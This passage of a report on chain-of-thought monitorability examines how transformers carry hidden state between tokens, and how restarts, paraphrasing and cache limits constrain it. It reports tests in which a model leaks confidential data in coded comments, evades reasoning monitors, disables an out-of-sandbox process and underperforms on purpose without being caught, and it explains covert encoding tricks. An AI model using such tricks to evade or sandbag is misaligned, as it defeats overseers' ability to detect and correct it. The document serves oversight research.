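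Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, tried an early version with open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its current state, which here is a piece of text. The model reads a question and writes a chain of thought of 50 to 150 tokens. The program then removes the question, and the model has to answer from the chain of thought alone. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning to write reasoning that makes the right answer likely, and trained a second model that could still see the question. The table gives accuracy in percent:

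| Benchmark | Before training | Reasoning alone | Question still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |

The restriction lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, and most of that drop came from MMLU. On GSM8K, a model trained with a simpler version of the method scored 62.2% under the same restriction, so the gap there is probably not inherent to the restriction. On MMLU, every restricted version did much worse than the model that had access to the question.

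When the researchers damaged the written reasoning, the restricted model lost 8.9 points more accuracy on average than the other one. This is expected of a model that has only the text to work from, and it confirms that the answer depends on the text. The reasoning also helped other models predict the answer, including the much weaker GPT-2, which presumably couldn't read a sophisticated code. So the text has ordinary content, but it could also contain a coded message. Viteri and colleagues accept that a model might work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to fit. Their method ensures that the text is sufficient for the answer, but not that it describes how the model found it.

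*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) applies restarts to much longer reasoning. Its method, Delethink, lets a model write up to 8,000 tokens, then clears the cache and starts again from the question and the last 4,000 tokens. Suppose the question is A B and the model has written C D E F. Delethink keeps A B E F and the model processes them afresh, so the new state at E contains nothing the model computed from C or D. Sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to recent ones, also drops C and D eventually, but it keeps the state computed at E while D was still in the window, and that state may hold information about D.

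On three mathematics competitions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to reason this way for up to 24,000 tokens, matched or outperformed the same model trained with its full history. Restarts also save computation on long reasoning, because attention never has to cover a long text. For reasoning that averages 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 processor instead of 27. But the program processes each carried-over token twice, and below about 32,000 tokens a restarting model can need more computation than an ordinary one.

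Existing models could also work this way without training. Across three R1-Distill models and four benchmarks, restarts lowered the score in only 2 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, by at most half a point, although the restarted runs could also run longer. When these models wrote in chunks of 8,000 tokens, cutting the carried text from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 made almost no difference, but Qwen3 30B did worse with less carried text. With chunks of only 2,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models almost never finished. Models also did worse with restarts on large crosswords, where they have to remember more filled-in words than the carried text can hold.

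Carrying 1,000 tokens limits what crosses each boundary to at most about 17,000 bits, all in text that a monitor can read. A hidden intermediate result at a discarded token is lost unless the model wrote it down. However, the model rereads the question after every restart and may reach the same conclusion again. For example, a model that decides to cheat because the task offers an opportunity can make the same decision in every chunk without remembering it.

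In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let the model choose when to stop and write a summary. They split existing reasoning into segments of up to 6,000 tokens and had another model summarise each stage in up to 1,000 tokens. They fine-tuned models on the result, then used reinforcement learning on whole series of rounds. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose by 21%, 9% more than with ordinary reinforcement learning on long reasoning. Answers on AIME 2025 took 32.8% less time, and training was 18.2% faster.

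Two features of this training are less welcome to an overseer. A wrong answer earns nothing, while a correct answer reached in n rounds, with φ rounds allowed, can earn

1 − ((n − 1)/φ)²

With five rounds allowed, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 after one round and 0.84 after three. The reward therefore favours fewer restarts, and each restart avoided preserves state that the program would have discarded. Fixed boundaries like those in Delethink don't have this problem. Every summary is also rewarded when the answer is correct, so training favours summaries that are useful to the model, even if people can't follow them. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that a model under a tight limit may learn to pack broader ideas into single tokens, which could also make the text harder to read.

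A developer can check the program's code to confirm that no keys or values cross the boundary. The developer can then test the summary by having another model of similar ability continue from it. If that model does much worse than the original, the summary may contain something that only its writer can use.

### Rewording the text

After a restart, a standard transformer has only the text and what it can derive again from the prompt. It can therefore pass a hidden message only through its choice of words, which a second model can disrupt by rewording the text before the first model reads it back.

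Suppose a model encodes bits by writing "big" or "large". Over 100 such choices it can send 100 bits, and a paraphraser that picks between the two words at random erases all of them. Rewording the text also changes the latent state if the program recomputes the cache, because the new tokens produce new keys and values. If the program leaves the old cache in place, the model will continue from the state of the original words.

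Rewording has to preserve the meaning, or the model can't continue its work, so a message that depends on the meaning survives. Anwar and colleagues' model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Replacing "Sun" with "daylight" might break that code, but a model that had learned to mention something bright for heads and something dark for tails could still read "daylight" as heads. A message can also depend on which facts the text mentions. And the state computed from the reworded text will contain most of what the old one did about the topic, since the topic is the same.

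A paraphraser has to leave numbers, names and program code unchanged. Viteri and colleagues found that randomly replacing 20% of the characters in written additions eliminated about half of the correct answers. A careful paraphraser would do far less damage, but because it would have to keep the digits, a model could still hide bits in digits that don't affect the result.

Paraphrasing requires an extra model run for every passage, and the paraphraser can introduce mistakes. To test for a code, a developer can compare the model's accuracy when it continues from its own words with its accuracy when it continues from the reworded text. A drop could come from a broken code or from bad paraphrasing. To help tell the two apart, the developer can run the same paraphraser on reasoning written by people and measure how much accuracy falls.

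### Fewer layers and early exits

A shallower model can do fewer hidden steps per token. Under Sheffield and colleagues' formula, cutting the 100-layer model to 50 layers would halve its depth to 4,300. The model would then have to write down more of its reasoning or fail at the task.

Karthik, Liza and Mariia explain in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* why developers are unlikely to choose this. To match a large model, a small one has to learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, where extra computation improves a model much less than in pretraining. They also suspect that some work, such as recalling a fact, is more efficient inside the layers, and that writing it out adds tokens but little accuracy.

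One proposal is to keep the large model but let it stop early on easy tokens, so that less spare computation is left for preparing hidden results that later tokens could use. A small component at every fifth layer gives a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, its running vector passes unchanged through the remaining layers, and the final step predicts the next token from it. In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate its full-depth version, stopping where an intermediate layer's prediction is already close to the last layer's. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and penalises the use of later layers.

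The results they report cover only the first stage, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. They tested it on 50 school mathematics problems, with GPT-5 rating how coherent the text was. The setting in the first column controls how closely an intermediate prediction has to match the final one:

| Setting | Tokens that stopped early | Average saving in layers | Coherence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
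| 0.25 (loosest) | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| 4 (strictest) | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |

The middle setting, which Karthik and colleagues chose for further work, saves fewer than two layers per token. The loosest setting saves about six, but the text is almost incoherent. These results don't show that reasoning moved into the text, which the researchers plan to test by replacing parts of the chain of thought. They also warn that the model might learn to write filler to gain time for computation.

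Early exits are also a weak safeguard because the model can still use all 28 layers at any token, so the upper limit on hidden steps doesn't change. Using fewer layers on average would reduce hidden work only if the model also exited early at the tokens where it would otherwise have planned something. To guarantee a lower limit, a developer has to remove layers or impose a cap that the model can't override.

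### Smaller, coarser and noisier caches

Companies already shrink caches to save memory, by deleting entries, storing numbers with fewer digits or merging tokens. Some methods remove 80% to 90% of the cache with little effect on standard benchmarks, but multi-step reasoning gets worse after much smaller cuts. Wang (2026) analyses this in *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?* using a task called pointer chasing. The task has n numbered cards, each bearing the number of another card. The model starts at card 1, goes to the card named there, repeats this k times, and must give the last number without writing down any others.

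Let L be the number of layers and s the number of tokens that any layer may read. The answer depends on what k different cards say. Each layer can add at most s tokens to the set that the answer depends on, and the question itself counts as one, so 1 + Ls must be at least k. This proves that

L ≥ (k − 1)/s

With 1,001 moves and a cache of 8 tokens, the model needs at least 125 layers, so a 100-layer model must fail on some decks. With a cache of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives a minimum of only one layer, which every model meets.

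Wang also proves a limit that depends on precision. A model with H attention heads, m numbers per head and p bits per number can bring in at most Hmp bits per layer at the position that gives the answer. It must be able to distinguish n possible answers, so

L ≥ log₂ n / (Hmp)

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, Hmp is 65,536 bits. Picking one of 5,000 cards takes about 12 bits, so the limit has no practical effect. Even at one bit per number, it would be 4,096 bits. This result assumes that the whole computation runs at low precision, so it doesn't cover methods that only store the values more coarsely or merge tokens.

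Wang conjectures that for small caches the two requirements multiply, so that a model would need at least some constant times

⌈k/s⌉ × ⌈log₂ n / (Hmp)⌉

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. One step of the proof is missing. What Wang has proved is the weaker statement that the model must satisfy both limits separately, along with a construction that solves the task in not many more layers than the conjecture requires. For models of ordinary size the second factor equals 1, so even the full conjecture would add almost nothing. Wang also proves that a broad class of counting arguments can't give a stronger result for such models.

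It also matters which entries the program deletes. Suppose a method needs three lookups in a row on a large, randomly shuffled deck. If the program keeps half of the cards without looking at them, the method succeeds at most about 12.5% of the time. If the program follows the chain to choose which cards to keep, the success rate can reach 50%, which Wang proves is the best possible under the paper's assumptions. Practical methods tend to keep the entries that the model attends to most, which helps users but also preserves hidden chains. Random deletion would disrupt those chains more, but it would also disrupt legitimate reasoning.

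A very small cache could therefore lead a model to write out long chains of lookups, because the model can continue from each card it writes down. But the theorems don't rule out a single hidden lookup, because a cache of one token is enough when k is 1.

A decision to cheat may take only one bit, and a later token can read it in a single step. Even a very slow channel can carry that bit, just as it can carry a short encryption key.

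Adding noise to the carried state doesn't reliably stop a hidden message, because the model can repeat the message. Suppose a model stores one bit by moving a number up or down by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Anyone reading that number alone would get the bit wrong 42% of the time. If the model stores the same bit in 100 numbers with independent noise, their average gives the wrong answer only 2.3% of the time. A cache has room for far more than 100 copies. A model might not do this by default, but training it with the noise on could teach it to. Wang and colleagues add random noise to the fed-back state during training so that small errors don't build up over a long text.

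A smaller cache is no evidence that a message has gone. A developer who shrinks or blurs a cache should therefore test for the specific message that matters, by repeating the swap between two runs under the new settings and checking whether the later answer still changes.

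## Deciding what is acceptable and what to report

Every transformer still carries some hidden state between tokens after a developer restricts that state, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Evaluators of trusted computers had the same problem, because removing every covert channel would have slowed many systems too much. They set limits in bits per second and required vendors to document the remaining channels.

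### Limits for trusted computers

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria include a short guideline on how fast a covert channel may be. The National Computer Security Center summarised it as a policy for handling channels:

| Maximum rate | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Eliminate or slow the channel, because a system with such a channel hardly counts as secure |
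| 1 to 100 | Eliminate the channel or slow it to 1 bit per second where possible, and make its use auditable |
| 0.1 to 1 | Eliminate the channel where possible, and otherwise make its use auditable |
| Under 0.1 | Nothing |

Secure Xenix, a hardened version of UNIX, had channels in the two middle ranges. One program could signal to another at up to 47.6 bits per second by filling the system's table of open files, so the system's developers had reason to slow that channel. The directory channel described earlier reached 0.5 bits per second, because each failed attempt to delete a directory took about three seconds. That rate was acceptable if administrators could audit the channel.

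The top threshold, 100 bits per second, was roughly the speed of many computer terminals. The Department of Defense thought a system should not be called secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal normally displayed it. The 1 bit per second threshold was a compromise with performance. Some slow channels were so deeply built into a system that removing them would have been expensive or would have slowed down legitimate users.

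The Center admitted that no specific security policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1. It wanted the officials who approve a system for a particular site to set limits for that site, and gave two examples. One site processes satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second needs about 200 seconds to leak one image, so in an hour it leaks at most 18 images out of 10,000. An audit would very likely detect such long use, and the Center considered even this rate acceptable. The other site generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in less than 11 minutes. Protecting it for its whole life requires a limit of about

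64 bits / 28,800 seconds = 0.002 bits per second

The acceptable rates at the two sites differ by a factor of five million.

A spy also won't necessarily choose the fastest channel. Signals sent through processor scheduling could reach 300 bits per second, but other programs add noise that the spy can't control. The slow directory channel has no such noise, so the Center thought a spy would be more likely to use it, unless the risk of an audit deterred them.

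Vendors also had to report the results of their analysis, the trade-offs they had made in restricting channels, and the maximum rate of every known storage channel whose use an audit couldn't detect. They had to test their restrictions and report those results too. The Center wanted independent evaluators to get the same answer when they applied the same method to the same material. Vendors had to make auditing possible, but nobody had to switch it on, which left a large gap.

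### Limits for hidden reasoning

The old thresholds are useless for a transformer's cache because whether a model passes depends on which information the limit covers. The 80-layer model discussed earlier stores about 2.6 million bits per token. At 50 tokens per second, that is 131 million bits per second, over a million times the highest threshold. If the limit covered only information that the text doesn't determine, the rate would be zero.

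A rate per second is also the wrong measure, because faster hardware raises it without letting the model plan anything more complicated. The Center's reasoning about keys would also produce a limit that no transformer could meet. If the message is a single bit, such as whether the model has recognised a test, and the task takes ten minutes, the channel would have to stay below 1/600 bits per second, or about 0.0017.

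A developer could instead limit the length of hidden reasoning, the difficulty of what the model can do without writing, or the share of harmful acts that escape detection. The numbers here are only illustrations:

| What to limit | Example of a limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | No hidden chain over 20,000 operations in a whole output | Allows harmful decisions that take few steps |
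| Task difficulty | A 50% time horizon of at most 20 minutes without written reasoning | The model may underperform on purpose |
| Detection | Monitors catch at least 99% of successful sabotage in tests | Real attempts may differ from the tests |

Only the depth limit applies before training, when the design is still easy to change. It holds whatever the model learns, but it doesn't show whether the model uses its depth for planning or for normalisation.

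A limit on task difficulty is closer to what overseers care about. However, a 50% time horizon is a lenient measure, because a model that fails at most long tasks may still succeed at some. With the curve used for time horizons, and a slope of 1, a model with a horizon of 20 minutes would solve 10% of three-hour problems:

1 / (1 + 180/20) = 0.10

If a single success could do serious harm, a developer should set the limit at a much lower success rate than 50%.

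The detection limit is the only one that covers short decisions, because it applies no matter how much reasoning went into an act. But showing that a monitor meets it can take many tests. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attempts, a tester needs 299 independent attempts without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At the same confidence level, catching 40 out of 40 attempts only shows that the miss rate is below about 7%.

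These weaknesses hardly overlap, so it makes sense to combine the limits. A limit on depth restricts what a model could learn to hide, and detection tests cover acts that need little reasoning. The test of task difficulty measures how much of the permitted depth the model has learned to use.

### What readable reasoning costs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a brief on chain-of-thought monitoring in January 2026. It recommended four norms for developers:

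- Develop tests of monitorability, and publish the results with each model where appropriate.
- All else equal, don't train the chain of thought to look nice.
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until interpretability tools offer similar insight.
- Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

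The Forum also declined to recommend that companies publish their models' chains of thought, because public scrutiny could push developers to tidy them up. Outsiders can therefore check the reasoning only if a company gives them access.

The phrase "all else equal" leaves the hardest cases open. Developers are interested in latent feedback because it improves performance, so all else is not equal. The Forum gave one example, that a developer might give up a slight capability gain to avoid making the text much harder to read, but it set no threshold. It added that other considerations might override several of its recommendations. For instance, rewarding good individual steps might make a model safer even though it involves training the chain of thought.

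How well such a norm holds depends on how much it costs developers to follow. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo define the monitorability tax as a developer's overall cost of keeping a model monitorable, compared with the benefit to society. They describe a coordination problem in which every company might be better off if all of them kept their models' reasoning readable, but each may fear that a rival will switch to a cheaper design. Depending on the size of the tax, they think the solution could be a voluntary agreement, national policy or an international agreement, each with some way to verify compliance.

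The evidence so far suggests that switching off feedback reduces the performance of small models modestly. In the models of Wang and colleagues, which have 1 billion parameters, it would lower scores by about 1.7 percentage points on average. Some restrictions on trusted computers had a comparable effect. One method blurred the clocks that programs used for timing signals, and slowed a VAX computer by 5% to 6%. But nobody has published a measurement of the loss for a leading model, where a few points could decide which product customers choose. Readable text also has to be monitored. OpenAI runs a monitor on all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute.

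Researchers also disagree about how much the benefit is worth. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that readable reasoning was always too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety, and that developers shouldn't depend on it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls it the best current tool and thinks losing it would be a tragedy. Both could be right, since a temporary method can still be worth preserving until something replaces it. Tools for reading latent state can't replace it yet. In the trial described earlier, auditors who used the best of them still usually missed the hidden motive.

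### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra's design

These questions became a public dispute over GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before its release on 3 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built it as a looped transformer. Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed safety researchers because some of the model's reasoning steps would not appear in natural language. Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues at OpenAI accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning readable.

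Looping alone is not a good reason to think that a model hides its reasoning. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers adds computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, and doesn't suppress the visible chain of thought. A model with more loops may need to write fewer steps, but so may a larger model without loops. The comparison with ordinary layers holds only if no late loop passes state to an early loop at the next token.

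During this dispute, Pachocki gave the figure mentioned earlier, a computation depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several critics withdrew their strongest warnings after reading it.

MBaert's objection that the figure may cover only a single token is still the most important, but the figure has simpler problems too. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so nobody outside the company can turn "a factor of two" into a number. Readers also can't tell from the figure how many loops the trained model could use. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn with up to 64 loops, although they had rarely trained it with that many. Greenblatt's main worry was that OpenAI or a competitor would increase the number later. Pachocki was describing the models of September 2026, so his assurance doesn't necessarily apply to later ones such as GPT-6.2.

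OpenAI could settle most of this without publishing the architecture. It would need to disclose the length of the longest path that avoids the text over a whole output, as a multiple of the same figure for an open model. It would also need to say whether any loop reads state from a later loop at an earlier token, and the largest number of loops at which the model works well. So far, the critics have shown only that the published figure allows a long hidden chain, not that Astra has one.

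### How well monitors could follow Astra

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The dispute about architecture partly obscured this clearer finding. The details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model.

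In ordinary tests, where nobody asked the model to hide anything, monitors that read only the model's reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When Astra wrote as much as Sol, the gap largely closed on several tests but not on two. In those two, a change in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the change.

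Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but the reasons were not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures. Sol concealed them in image details and the initial letters of lines, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments on a web page. OpenAI concluded that Astra was no less inclined to hide the leak but was worse at doing so.

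The results of the adversarial tests depended heavily on what the monitor could see:

| What researchers told Astra to do | Monitor reads only the reasoning | Monitor also reads the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target | Caught every time | Caught every time |
| The same, after hearing that a monitor reads its reasoning | Caught much less often | Caught every time |
| Secretly disable a process outside its sandbox | Sometimes evaded, mostly at low reasoning effort | No successful evasion |
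| Do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and evade detection | Caught in under 11% of cases | Caught in almost no cases |

In the second row, the model wrote less reasoning without being told to evade the monitor, and some successful attacks at the highest effort settings had no written reasoning at all. Reading the actions solved this problem, because an attack requires actions that leave a trace. Deliberately doing badly on a test may leave no trace, since a wrong answer looks the same whether or not it is deliberate. The monitor in the last cell was the first layer of OpenAI's general production system, so one built to detect underperformance might do better. OpenAI still concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming.

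A developer who limits task difficulty has to trust that the model is trying. Astra can apparently fail on purpose when told to, with little risk of detection, so its scores don't set a firm upper limit on its abilities.

Astra also controlled its reasoning much better than Sol. When researchers gave it rules about what its reasoning should contain, it followed them in 60.9% of texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one case, they asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. This shows that fluent, readable text can be useless to a monitor. It doesn't show a long hidden chain of reasoning behind the text, because recalling a name takes little computation.

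The most reassuring test used mathematics problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. The researchers told Astra to solve one secretly during a programming task and hide the answer in its code. A monitor looking for unrelated mathematics always caught it. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't conceal reasoning it needs to write down, and that evasion may be largely limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. The result is what one would expect from an ordinary transformer, and is some evidence against Astra carrying a long hidden chain of reasoning between tokens.

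The boundary is probably less sharp than this test suggests, because the test's monitor knew what kind of reasoning to look for. A model planning sabotage could write down the innocent parts, such as how a server works, and hide only the purpose. It may therefore need to hide only a small part of the reasoning the task requires.

OpenAI says it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. It is also quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's better control over its reasoning. This control goes along with a greater ability to act or answer without writing out any reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who was investigating the cause at OpenAI, said the control had increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. This suggests that the cause lies in training.

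But the correlation doesn't rule out the architecture as a cause. OpenAI's later lifecycle study linked some architecture changes to stronger hidden reasoning, which could help a model control its text. Critics also think the drop is too large for the general trend to explain. They cite AISI's finding that Astra's time horizon on mathematics is more than eight times Sol's, though AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. To answer the question, researchers would need to train two versions of a model the same way, one with loops and one with an equal number of ordinary layers, and compare their monitorability.

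OpenAI released Astra because it considered the model better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging but hard to interpret when monitoring has also become less reliable. If the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch fell from 90% to 45%, the number of flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol. The tests don't show a drop in detection that large when monitors could read everything, so some of the improvement is probably real. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) also describes how models may become safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

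OpenAI has promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gave a reason for the promise, but no number for the limit that anyone could check. The criteria for trusted computers did include numbers, though with little justification. Outside checks are already difficult, since AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it needed were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

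### Redwood Research's proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies could disclose instead of asking the public to trust such statements. It calls for regular reports on architecture, evidence about monitorability that outside experts can review, and a published policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning.

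The architecture reports would use opaque serial depth and cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes. Redwood wants prototypes included because it is easier to abandon a design before building products on it. A company would publish the highest depth among the models it uses to any real extent, along with the depth of typical ones. It would also apply the same method to open models and ideally report its own figures as multiples of theirs, to avoid comparing them with a secret baseline such as GPT-4.

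An outside evaluator would verify the figures without having to see the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator. Interviews would protect trade secrets but could miss a path that nobody thought to mention, such as a memory-saving option that lets early loops read later ones. A stronger check would be to run Brown-Cohen and colleagues' published program on the company's own computers, so that the evaluator sees the method and the result but not the company's code. The evaluator would still have to confirm that the code that was checked is the code in use.

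Redwood Research also wants companies to say whether their agents communicate in latent state, store memories in it or receive each other's caches, because depth does not fully measure communication between agents. An analyst needs the same information to list a system's carriers.

Instead of depth, or in addition to it, a company could measure whether a new design improves answers without written reasoning more than its gain in general ability would predict. Suppose that in past models, every 10-point gain in general ability came with a 4-point gain in ability without written reasoning. A design that gained 10 points in the first and 9 in the second would stand out, whatever its depth. This measures what the model can do, but a model could distort the result by underperforming on purpose. Redwood suggests training the model on similar tasks first, which would make it harder for the model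 to hide its ability.

Outside experts would review the evidence on monitorability about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increased depth. They would see unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their conclusions, leaving out trade secrets where necessary. In its policy, each company would name the designs it considers risky, state what test results would show that such a design is harmless, and explain how it trades performance against monitorability. Companies would also disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to risky designs.

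This is close to what vendors of trusted computers had to do, and it would have answered most of the questions about Astra before they became a dispute. It sets no limit on depth or evasion, which seems reasonable while researchers still disagree about how depth affects monitoring. But disclosure alone won't stop a company from adopting a less readable design when its competitors are gaining from one.

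### A report on an imaginary model

A short report could cover the whole analysis for one system. The example below describes Heron, a fictional model with invented test results. Heron has 50 layers and runs the middle 25 three times for each token, so a token passes through 25 + 3 × 25 = 100 layers. Each of its vectors has 8,192 numbers, and its context window holds up to 131,072 tokens. The depth figures use the approximate formula from Sheffield and colleagues.

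| Part of the report | Heron, used as a programming agent |
|---|---|
| Policy | Monitors must be able to detect any attempt to disable oversight or copy the model's weights. Harmless hidden computation is acceptable. |
| Carriers | Heron has a standard cache with separate entries for each loop, and each loop reads only its own entries. Agents exchange text only, and no latent state survives a session. An outside evaluator compared saved state from 500 outputs with one parallel pass over the text and found only rounding differences. |
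| Depth bound | The longest hidden chain is 8,600 operations, both for one token and for a whole output. This is 4.4 times the figure for Gemma 3 1B. With six loops, the most at which Heron works well, it would be 15,050. |
| Ability without writing | The 50% time horizon on mathematics is 12 minutes, or 15 minutes with filler tokens. Testers first trained Heron on similar problems to make deliberate failure less likely. |
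| Detection | Testers told Heron to evade monitoring and collected 300 successful acts of sabotage. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught 210. A monitor reading everything caught 297, so with 95% confidence it misses no more than 2.6% of such acts. Monitors caught only 20% of deliberate failures on tests. |
| Measures taken | The server limits Heron to three loops, although six would raise its average benchmark score by 1.1 points. A monitor reads all reasoning and actions, and Heron can't change its own permissions without human approval. |
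| Residual risk | Heron can make a short harmful decision without writing it down, and about 1% of tested sabotage escaped detection. Its ability scores may be too low if it failed on purpose. These results don't cover attacks unlike those in the tests. |
| Decision | The developer accepts these risks for programming inside a sandbox, but not for managing the servers that run the monitor. It will repeat the analysis before adding loops, sharing caches between loops or agents, or deploying a retrained version. |
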